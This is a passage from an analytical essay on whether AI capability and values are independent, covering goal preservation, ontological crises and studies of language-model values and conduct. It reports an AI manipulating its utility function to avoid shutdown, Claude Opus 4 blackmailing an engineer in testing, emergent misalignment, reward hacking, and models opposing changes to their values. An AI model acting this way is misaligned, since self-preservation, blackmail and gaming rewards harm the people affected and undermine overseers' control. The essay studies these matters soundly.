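Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, U₀ is the agent's utility function today, and Uₜ is the one it will have at time *t*. Suppose the organiser has ten years of work ahead and could vaccinate 1,000 children a year, or take the pill and collect 5,000 stamps a year. At one point per child or stamp, refusing the pill scores 10,000 by her present goals and taking it scores zero. If she judged each year by the goals she would have that year, taking the pill would score 50,000 and refusing it 10,000. An agent that judged this way would score even higher by giving itself a utility function that awards the maximum to every outcome.

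*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges changes to itself by its present utility function will not modify that function. In this model the agent changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement, since otherwise the change isn't worth the effort. A real agent without that rule might switch between goals it expected to turn out equally well.

People often don't behave like the agents in these proofs. Bostrom suggests that we let our final goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are. Häggström likewise attributes human flexibility to confusion, and thinks a paperclip maximiser would stick to its goal because it would know what it wanted. The closest human equivalent he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

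The addict also shows why people might change their goals without being confused. If he loves his mother, he may gladly take a pill that ends his craving, because he can judge the craving by something else he cares about. The argument for goal protection therefore implies that an agent will protect its goals as a whole, and may sacrifice one for the rest. An expulsion organiser who also loved a neighbour from the minority might give up his campaign for the neighbour's sake, or he might equally decide that the friendship was a weakness he had to overcome.

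### Four reasons to change a goal

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. The first is signalling. If suppliers can see the organiser's motives and don't trust her to pay, she may gain by coming to value honest dealing for its own sake and letting them verify the change. Second, other people may have preferences about what an agent wants, so it may change its goals to please or frustrate them. Third, an agent may have preferences about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Fourth, it may save storage by deleting part of its utility function that will almost certainly never affect a decision, such as detailed preferences about the weather on a planet it will never reach.

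None of these reasons favours good goals in general. Someone who wants to become compassionate already has a fairly good goal, and a death squad recruit who wants to become pitiless has the same kind of reason to change.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, but they argue that dropping a goal is not itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

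Suppose the organiser takes the stamp pill this evening and the clinic opens tomorrow. She still wants the children vaccinated this evening, but she hasn't missed any vaccinations yet. By the time she misses them all tomorrow, she will no longer have that goal. So she never seems to be failing at a goal she has at the time. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and they don't predict that machines will abandon their goals. They claim only that abandoning a goal would not be an instrumental mistake.

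The natural reply is that she makes the mistake this evening, when she swallows the pill. She wants the children vaccinated, she knows that the pill will prevent it, and she takes it anyway. If she had sold her only refrigerated lorry this evening, nobody would excuse her because the clinic hadn't opened yet. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that losing a goal differs from losing other means. Without the lorry, she would wake up with a goal she couldn't achieve, but after the pill she would wake up without the goal. Critics respond that means-irrationality is the failure to take a necessary step, whether or not anyone later regrets it.

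Which side is right depends on what "instrumental rationality" means. If it means minimal coherence, she can satisfy it either by adopting the necessary means or by giving up the end. She is never incoherent if she gives up the end in the very act of choosing the pill, so the timing objection is a good one against this standard. The objection is much weaker if instrumental rationality means skill at planning, as it does for Bostrom. Such a planner judges tonight's options by what it wants tonight, and would therefore rate the pill poorly.

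Gallow finds that even Sia, whose desires are random, is biased towards preserving them. This supports Bostrom here because it concerns what a planner would tend to choose. If the timing objection succeeded completely, it would permit an agent to drop vaccination as freely as expulsion.

### Goals that other agents can see

Signalling can change an agent's goals much more than Bostrom's short list suggests. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström, describes a paperclip maximiser that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes,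 and makes the change easy to verify.

The machine would change its utility function because doing so serves its original goal of making paperclips. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1,000 paperclips if it stays unchanged, for an average of 100. With the new utility function, it has a 90% chance of surviving to make 500, for an average of 450. Later the machine extends its concern to all of humanity for similar reasons, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to.

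The paper gives three conditions that usually have to hold before an agent changes its utility function. The agent must expect the change to serve its old utility function better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see its utility function at least partly. Häggström's later reply to Müller and Cannon adds a more direct example. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems orders a paperclip maximiser to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that the example seems to fail for agents that follow functional decision theory, a controversial approach designed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

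These pressures don't consistently make an agent nicer. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. One that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. An agent may also gain by coming to want revenge even when taking it would hurt the agent itself, because others will then be afraid to attack it.

Even honesty can be a disadvantage. In another of the paper's examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. If the agent cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the agent loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows the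 agent can lie, its announcements carry no information and the attacker always raids. If destruction is a loss of 10 and a raid is a loss of 2, the honest agent loses 5 on average and the agent that can lie loses 2.

A series of sensible changes can also end in disaster by the agent's original standard. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. War would leave 100 of each item, worth 100 by the shared function, while surrender would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, worth 150, so both surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it agreed to every step. It could have protected itself by ruling out in advance any later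 change that was bad by its original goal. But its partner would have had less reason to trust it if a later change could easily erase its fondness for thumbtacks.

How much an agent's goals change depends on its competition. An agent far more powerful than all others can keep any goal. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably change its goals somewhat. Goals change most among many equally advanced agents that are all barely surviving, where those that devote a larger share of their utility function to winning over others get more resources. Any agent that devotes slightly less than its rivals dies, so the share rises towards 100% and little remains of the agents' original goals. They could agree to limit the share, but each would be tempted to cheat.

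This is why the paper counts its examples against strong orthogonality, which covers every environment, and not against the weak version. A defender of the strong version could object that a brilliant paperclip maximiser did exist in the crowded environment until it rewrote itself. The examples refute the strong version only if a pairing of intelligence and goal has to last. The result is still substantial, because people who worry about a capable agent with bad goals usually worry about what it will do over time.

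The direction of the change depends on who has power over the agent. An expulsion organiser who needs foreign loans may come to care about his lenders' good opinion, which may turn him against expulsions, since some lenders dislike them. An ambitious official in a government of fanatics has just as good a reason to become a fanatic. The families on the expulsion list can neither reward nor punish the organiser, so this mechanism gives him no reason to care about them.

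### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent may also lose a goal because the goal stops making sense. Writers on AI call this an ontological crisis. It happens when an agent has defined its goal in terms of one picture of the world and then learns that the picture is wrong. The 2020 paper gives the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. Its utility function scores states of a world with a heaven in it. The AI needs to translate those scores to the world it now believes in, but the function doesn't specify how.

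The expulsion organiser could have the same problem. Suppose the province's records list 1,000 minority families and 9,000 others, and he believes that the two groups have never mixed. A genealogist then shows him that 600 of the minority families have some majority ancestors and that 3,000 of the others have some minority ancestors. He would now want to expel 4,000 families if "the minority" means anyone with a minority ancestor, but only 400 if it means people with no other ancestors. Both definitions matched his list while he believed that nobody had mixed, so his original goal doesn't determine which one he should use. He might also decide that the category is meaningless and abandon the expulsion.

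When persecutors have had trouble defining the group they target, they have often changed the definition and kept the goal. Nazi officials had no biological test for race, so a decree of November 1935 classified people largely by how many of their grandparents had belonged to the Jewish religious community. Learning that a hated group has no sharp boundary does remove one bad argument for hating it, and some people presumably do give up their hatred. But people can also give up good goals when their beliefs change. A missionary who nurses the sick to save their souls may stop nursing when he stops believing in souls.

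Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, thinks that people survive ontological crises because they have no single, fixed utility function. A person's priorities shift slightly between making coffee in the morning and walking home in the evening, and so does their response to the crisis. People also imagine other points of view and keep parts of them. Some responses work better than others, and the person gradually settles into a revised set of values. Gillis infers that the values of any AI able to do pioneering science, including working out how human minds function, would have to be able to drift in the same way. On this view, an AI that could never develop any goal besides making paperclips would be too rigid to make the discoveries it needed to take over the world.

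Gillis's inference is doubtful for goals about ordinary objects. People learned that metal consists of atoms, and then that atoms obey quantum mechanics, and could still recognise a paperclip. A machine that wanted paperclips could keep its goal through the same changes in physics, but one that cared about souls could not. The argument works better for goals that depend on disputed concepts, such as race, honour or the will of God, as many fanatics' goals do.

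Gillis does not claim that goals would drift towards anything good. He suggests that minds might be drawn towards maximising their options, and he expects a dangerous machine to drift into some "possibly weirdly alien" utility function before it consumes the universe. He hopes that a mind built to absorb other perspectives would find some value in ours, but he repeatedly calls this hope small.

### Whether ability and values grow together

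The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Gillis. He argues that an advanced intelligence acts on itself whenever it thinks, so it is absurd to imagine its deepest goal as a fixed command outside its thinking. He thinks only the drive to become more intelligent, which he calls the will-to-think, would remain. A mind without this drive would plausibly achieve little. But having one goal doesn't exclude having others. An agent could value thought for its own sake and also want a province without the minority, just as many scholars have loved both learning and their nation's wars. If Land were right that intelligence eventually displaces every other goal, it would displace kindness as well as cruelty.

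Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) turns Land's picture into a claim that can be tested against theory. This claim, the "Diagonality Thesis", is that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects it because the standard accounts of an ideal reasoner don't fix its utility function or the initial probabilities it should assign to untestable claims. Two ideal reasoners with the same evidence could therefore permanently want different things.

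Taylor also rejects Arbital's strong form of orthogonality, on which pursuing a goal intelligently is no harder than the goal itself makes it. On her view, minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Learning changes some of what an agent cares about, as in an ontological crisis, but doesn't determine what it ends up valuing. She calls this relation oblique, after a line that is neither parallel to an axis nor at right angles to it. This seems to describe people better than either extreme. It implies that capability and goals are related, but gives no reason to expect more capable agents to have better goals.

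*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition between agents. The essay accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that strange minds are possible. But it argues that we should not expect a mind that can reflect on itself and repeatedly improve to stay bound to a shallow goal it happened to pick up in training. It argues that among agents that compete and rebuild themselves, those whose goals favour learning and keeping options open will tend to outlast those that care only about something like paperclips.

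Critics in the discussion of the essay replied that its argument does not refute orthogonality, because even the strong form concerns what someone who fully understood intelligence could build. They said it was obvious that some goals are more likely than others to emerge from a struggle, and added that selection takes time and requires rivals. An agent that gains a decisive lead early may face no further competition, and then nothing would remove its original goal. The essay's argument is therefore about the correlation claim, and its strength depends on how long serious competition lasts.

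Competition penalises any goal that uses up resources without bringing in more. A state that deports skilled workers may lose ground to its rivals for this reason, but so may a state that cares for people who will never work again. The essay doesn't claim otherwise, and it predicts that any common endpoint will be the improvement of intelligence itself.

Only *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August 2026, suggests that the connection might make AI systems decent. It starts from internal signals that evolved in organisms, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Such signals also direct attention, and the paper argues that no intelligence could manage without them. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent that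 first built a neutral model of the world and then evaluated every plan would never finish, so agents need values to determine what is relevant.

The calculation is correct, but it isn't enough to support the paper's argument. Chess programs defeat every human player without examining all those sequences. They use shortcuts to estimate which positions are promising, and those shortcuts serve only the goal of winning. Planning in the wider world also requires shortcuts, perhaps thousands of them, but they can all serve one terrible goal. The paper lists sunspots and nesting birds among the endless obstacles that a paperclip maximiser would have to consider, but an experienced organiser of expulsions ignores both as easily as a vaccinator does.

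For language models, the paper argues instead that they absorb moral values together with knowledge, because they learn from human writing, most of which condemns murder and theft. On this view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because that would not seem a plausible continuation of the text. This is a reason to expect such models to start with more humane goals than a randomly chosen mind. But the paper's claim that unethical continuations are practically certain not to occur is too strong. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in testing, and that was also a plausible continuation, since human writing contains many examples of blackmail.

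On this account, a model's decency comes from the people whose writing it learned from and whatever its developers did afterwards. A model trained mainly on a regime's propaganda could acquire the regime's values in the same way and become just as fluent.

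## Whether capability and values go together in trained AI models

Researchers can test the correlation claim on language models in ways they can't with people. They can ask dozens of models of very different ability the same questions, or retrain one model and see which of its qualities change together.

"Values" means several things in these tests. Some tests measure moral knowledge, meaning whether a model can tell what people consider wrong. Others record the priorities a model states when asked. Tests of conduct, which include propensity tests, measure what a model does. An ethics professor who follows none of her own advice would do well on the knowledge tests, could state any priorities she liked, and would fail only the conduct tests.

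### The training confound

Most studies compare released models, which differ in more than ability. Before release, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, partly to make it behave well. The companies with the strongest models often do the most fine-tuning for this purpose. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Character Training* that leading laboratories train their models to have a particular character, while publicly available methods still aim only at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

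Suppose a company trains a small, a medium and a large model in good conduct for one, two and four weeks respectively. If size has no effect on misconduct and each doubling of this training halves it, the models might misbehave in 40%, 20% and 10% of tests. A chart of the results would show misconduct falling as models get larger, even though the difference came from the training. If the company had trained the small model for four weeks and the large one for one week, the chart would show misconduct rising with size.

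A raw correlation between capability and good values is evidence about whether the two go together in the agents that actually arise, whatever the cause. But it can't show that capability causes good values, or that a developer who skipped training for those values would get them anyway. To find that out, researchers have to change a model's values or its capability while keeping the other fixed.

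### Moral dilemmas and stated priorities

The largest study of model size and moral judgement, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto gave 5,000 or 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations, which ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, species and number, and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how strongly each factor affected a model's choices, then measured how far the resulting profile was from the human average.

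Larger models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. (A rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.) But a model ten times larger was only about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger.

Takemoto found that neither model family nor release date explained the result. But release date is a poor proxy for the amount of value training, since two models released in the same month can differ greatly in how much they received. Takemoto mostly tested models already tuned for conversation, and accepts that only controlled experiments could isolate the effect of size.

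Part of the trend may reflect how well models understand the dilemmas. A small model that misreads them and answers almost at random will show no preference for sparing children or for sparing more people, so it will be far from the human average even without bad values. The average also includes whatever weight people gave to a pedestrian's social status and physical fitness, so it is not a moral standard.

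Capability had the opposite effect in a study of everyday wrongs. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the results with existing ratings from a nationally representative sample of Americans. For almost every developer, the larger, more capable models were further from the American average. They judged disloyalty and disobedience less harshly than people did, and cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly.

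This doesn't show that stronger models have worse values. Someone who thinks people defer too much to authority would say they have better ones, and the villagers who hide their neighbours from an expulsion would probably agree. Kirgis can't tell which stage of training caused the shift, but suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, a value developers deliberately encourage. If so, the shift comes from what developers wanted rather than from the models' ability.

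In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relationship between models' capability and their agreement with people about what matters in an AI. They asked 75 models and 376 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important various qualities are for a well-functioning AI. The qualities came under six headings, including performance, social good, ethics and agency (choosing one's own goals). A model scored well if its ratings rose and fell in the same pattern as the human average and by similar amounts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the highest score at 0.575, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 0.296. Models sold as small or fast averaged 0.411, premium models 0.334 and reasoning models 0.299.

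Most low-scoring models ranked the qualities in nearly the same order as people did but exaggerated the differences, which makes their low scores less alarming. On average the models rated ethics at 9.8 and agency at 1.8, compared with 6.9 and 3.6 for people. A model that rates ethics very high and its own independence very low therefore loses points for differing from the average American, though many people would welcome those ratings. Lau and colleagues also stress that they measured only what models state in answer to an abstract question.

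These three studies all measure models against human opinion. One found that larger models match it more closely, one found that they match it less closely, and one found no clear trend. The studies' methods differ enough to explain the disagreement. Takemoto's range includes tiny models that may barely follow the question, whereas Kirgis compared models that could all follow it easily. None of the three results supports the idea that models generally converge on good values as they become more able.

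### Resistance to pressure

A model might give a good answer and then drop it as soon as someone objects. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers each, then asked again, adding that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, without giving a reason. They counted how often a model gave up an answer that matched the answer key, and measured its capability by its accuracy on the factual questions.

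Kim and Flanigan found that more capable models were better at resisting misleading pressure about facts (ρ = −0.78 between capability and giving in), but that there was almost no correlation on moral questions (+0.03). On factual questions, models followed pressure towards the right answer more often than pressure away from it, but on moral questions they followed each about 37% of the time. They conclude that models can't tell good moral advice from bad, and that making models more capable is unlikely to solve the problem.

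The moral half of this result is weak evidence because the models' moral answers were no more accurate than guessing before anyone applied pressure. Accuracy averaged 50.3% on questions with two options, and GPT-4o, the strongest model on the factual questions, got 48.6%. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, the key divides them into "right" and "wrong" at random. The model would then give in to pressure equally often on both, however well or badly it reasoned about ethics. GPT-4o can discuss ordinary moral questions sensibly, so its below-chance score is reason to suspect a problem with the questions or with how Kim and Flanigan converted them to two options.

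How easily each model abandoned its moral answers had little to do with its ability. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13% of the moral answers that matched the answer key, and the smaller GPT-4o mini abandoned 68%. But Llama 3.2 1B, the least capable of the nine models, abandoned only 12%. This firmness doesn't show whether a model's values are good, since a model can be just as firm about a terrible answer.

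### Conduct when misconduct is possible

Tests of conduct come closest to what people worry about, but a model can score well on them because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the best known, gives a model harmful tasks with several steps and records how much of each task it completes. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran it and other safety tests on up to 22 models that companies released in 2024 and 2025. Of the 18 models that completed all three main tests, Llama 3.1 8B got the best AgentHarm score but was among the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. The safety score is one minus the share of the harmful task completed and doesn't count refusals separately, so a model that refuses gets the same credit as one that tries and fails.

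Wang and colleagues also used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Across 21 models, those that scored higher on knowledge tests were less likely to avoid this misconduct (ρ = −0.44) but were better at ordinary customer-service tasks (ρ = +0.60). One possible explanation for the misconduct is that blackmail takes some skill, since the model has to notice from a set of emails that it has something to threaten someone with. The correlation with avoiding misconduct weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models, and it was close to zero among models from the same developer. The comparison within developers is the most informative, because one company's models are more likely to have had similar value training.

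*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take dangerous actions with tools that testers give them, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safe conduct. If the relationship is linear, capability accounts for about 1% of the differences in safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet are both strong models, but Gemini was among the models most inclined to take the dangerous action, while Claude was much less inclined to do so than most models more capable than it. This difference more plausibly comes from their developers' choices than from any difference in intelligence.

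Models' conduct does vary with their capability on some tasks. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares 15 models on several tests of persuasion, including one that asks them to argue for a false claim. More capable models declined this task more often, with a correlation of 0.76. On a test in which the model tries to talk someone into paying it money, success was unrelated to capability (ρ = −0.04). The correlation with refusals may reflect training rather than capability itself, because developers train their best models to refuse to spread falsehoods.

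Capability also helps a model do what its user wants, which many researchers call alignment. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) examines how well 14 models identify what a user wants. Capability explained 43% of the differences between models on a set of professional tasks and 50% on a set of command-line tasks. On both sets, another 39% of the differences was independent of capability, so understanding users seems to be partly a separate quality. It isn't a moral quality, because a model that is excellent at working out what its user wants would be as useful to the expulsion organiser as to the vaccination organiser, unless something else made it refuse.

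### Narrow training that spreads

Retraining a single model avoids the confound, because the model before training serves as the comparison. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, meaning programs with flaws that an attacker could exploit. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and recommended wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

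According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misconduct did not spread in that experiment's controls, where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. A model learns to write the same flawed programs in the educational version as in the harmful one, but the apparent purpose of writing them differs. Learning a dangerous skill therefore doesn't by itself seem to have damaged the model's values.

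One could object that the retrained models had lost much of their ability and were producing disturbing nonsense, which a judge who reads only the answers could mistake for malice. Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark to distinguish lost ability from malice. They trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and asked them roughly 3,200 questions covering eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity. They left out questions on the subject of the training, discarded incoherent answers and tracked each model's general ability. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers.

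These second copies showed almost no increase in misconduct, which rules out the prompts and the fine-tuning process as the cause. Loss of ability explained little of the change in the other copies. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in quite different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the main result holds across many combinations of model and dataset.

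*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The experimenters then adjusted the retrained model's internal activity as it ran, using a pattern associated with honesty taken from the original model. Its honesty score rose to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both higher than before the retraining, though at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. The honesty pattern evidently still worked in the retrained model, which suggests that the training had changed which dispositions the model expressed without erasing the others.

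Broad misconduct can follow from reward hacking, where a model learns to collect rewards by cheating at a task, as well as from harmful examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists earlier experiments that found this, including in the kind of training that companies use for their real products. It also cites findings that models trained on different harmful datasets change internally in nearly the same direction, and that a general change of this kind is easier for the training process to find than a narrow one. It may therefore be hard to train a model that gives bad financial advice but is otherwise decent.

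*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) finds that training a model to follow one value changes its behaviour on others, even when nobody is trying to do harm. It covers 66 values that developers include in their published aims. The experimenters could predict the changes in behaviour better from the model's internal activity than from written descriptions of the values.

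These experiments show that engineers can't easily change one of a model's values and leave the rest as they were, which complicates the picture of a planner whose utility function can be swapped for any other. But the connections are among values rather than between values and capability. The experiments would support the objection to the independence claim only if giving a model worse values also made it much less capable, or if making it more capable corrected its values.

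### One model with several characters

Maiya and colleagues tested more directly whether models keep their abilities when their character changes. They gave each of three small open models eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity, and a malicious one that hides sabotage in seemingly helpful advice.

For each character, Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements describing how it thinks and behaves. A larger model answered questions while playing the character, and they trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and they trained it again on 12,000 of these texts. The new character usually persisted when the model was told to stop role-playing. The training also largely removed the differences between the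 original models. The average correlation between the three models' preferences among about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character.

Maiya and colleagues tested three of the characters on standard measures of ability. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

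| Character | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.4 | 74.1 | 60.6 |
| Devoted to humanity | 64.1 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Loving | 65.3 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Malicious | 53.9 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The benevolent characters barely changed the models' scores. The malicious character also had little effect on Qwen's score, but lowered Llama's by 13.5 points. On a test of school science, all three malicious models scored lower, with Llama falling from 59.2 to 41.9.

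Maiya and colleagues suggest that the malicious Llama's scores may have fallen because it was trained to give wrong answers, rather than because bad values damage ability. The description of the malicious character includes an instruction to give plausible but misleading information, and its training examples contain many subtly wrong answers. The scores fit this explanation. The largest losses were on tests of factual knowledge, while on a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, the malicious Llama lost about four points, the malicious Gemma was unchanged and the malicious Qwen gained almost eight. Someone could test the explanation by training a character that is malicious towards people but proud of its exam results.

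The experiment is good evidence that a model's character can change a great deal while its knowledge stays about the same. It is weaker evidence about planning, because all the tests were multiple-choice and every model had fewer than ten billion parameters. The malicious Qwen's MMLU score, for example, doesn't show whether it could organise lorries across a province.

These results and emergent misalignment count against the claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models cannot separate knowledge from values. Further training produced a malicious Qwen that knows as much as the loving one, so a developer with modest resources can evidently override the values that a model absorbed from human writing.

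### Coherent preferences and erratic mistakes

Capability may make a model's values more definite, even if it doesn't make them good. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked whether one utility function could account for each model's choices.

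A model's choices can't be ranked consistently if they go in circles, as when it prefers a parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Stronger models also came closer to weighing gambles as expected utility theory recommends. When they answered open questions, they more often chose the option that their other answers ranked highest, and the best models did so over 60% of the time.

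The preferences of stronger models were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to training on much the same text. The shared preferences were mixed, so they give moral realists only part of the convergence they might hope for. Stronger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, as Bostrom would expect of an agent with goals, though the study found no sign that they actively resist such changes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such preferences can be perfectly coherent, as Caligula's were.

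These are stated preferences between one-line descriptions, and a model has to answer each with a single letter. Longer work gives a different impression. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong result or by behaving erratically. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. An organiser who sends the lorries to the wrong village every morning has high bias if it is always the same village, and high variance if it is a different one each time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

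Several models attempted the same questions and programming tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its mistakes that were erratic. The effect of model size depended on the task. Within one family of models, the larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy.

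A larger model can make fewer erratic mistakes than a smaller one even if they account for a higher share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. The large model has less of both kinds of error, and its total error is 4 instead of 10. But variance, the erratic part, makes up 75% of its error, compared with 40% for the small model, so its remaining mistakes are harder to predict.

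The two studies are compatible. A strong model can have steady preferences between short descriptions and still behave erratically in a task with hundreds of steps. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems will more often cause something like an industrial accident than consistently pursue a bad goal. If so, models would often fail to act effectively on their values, whether those values were terrible or excellent. Hägele and colleagues' results also suggest that this offers limited protection against bad values, since averaging several attempts at a question reduced the erratic part of the error. A user usually can't repeat an action in the world and average the results, but other ways of catching errors may work there.

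Hägele and colleagues' inference also depends on developers having set the right goal. In these tests the right answer was clear, so almost any consistent error was a failure to learn what the training rewarded. They acknowledge that if the training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will learn it more accurately. As the model's other errors shrink, most of those left will come from the developer's mistake, which the model will reliably carry out.

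## How capability raises the harm fanatics do

A model that reliably carries out its developer's mistake does more damage than one that keeps failing, and the same is true of people. The fanatic objection, as first stated, multiplied an agent's capability by the worth of its goals. This shows that capability makes bad goals more harmful, but it doesn't explain how. An organiser who wants to expel a minority has to decide to try and then succeed, and the harm depends on how many families his plan reaches. Resolve, skill and resources affect these steps differently.

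### The harm formula

RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a study of how the United States should share out security grants among its cities, measures risk by multiplying three quantities. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way during a set period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage, and consequence is the average damage when it does. In plainer words:

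expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × scale of the harm

Roughly, resolve raises the chance of an attempt, skill raises the chance of success, and resources raise the scale. Suppose the expulsion organiser has a 20% chance of trying to empty the province this year, a 30% chance of succeeding if he tries, and enough lorries for 1,000 families. A season of rallies then doubles the chance that he tries, a staff course doubles his chance of success if he does, and a new budget doubles his fleet.

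| | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Families | Expected number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 60 |
| After the rallies | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 120 |
| After the course | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 240 |
| After the budget | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 480 |

The course adds 120 families to the number harmed here. If he had taken it before the rallies, it would have added only 60. The same training does twice the harm when the man who takes it is twice as determined, so a skill makes the most difference for the people who would put it to the worst use.

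The product is zero if any factor is zero. The vaccination organiser could plan an expulsion as well as anyone, but she would never attempt one, so training her adds nothing to the total. RAND likewise counts a person or group as a threat only if it has both the intent and the capability to do damage.

The three factors are not independent, because skill can raise the chance of an attempt as well as the chance of success. Under the rule for willingness to act, the somewhat reluctant zealot acts only when he is more than 38% confident of success. If he correctly puts his chance of success at 30%, he does not act. If the course raises it to 60%, he acts, and the expected number of families expelled rises from zero to 600.

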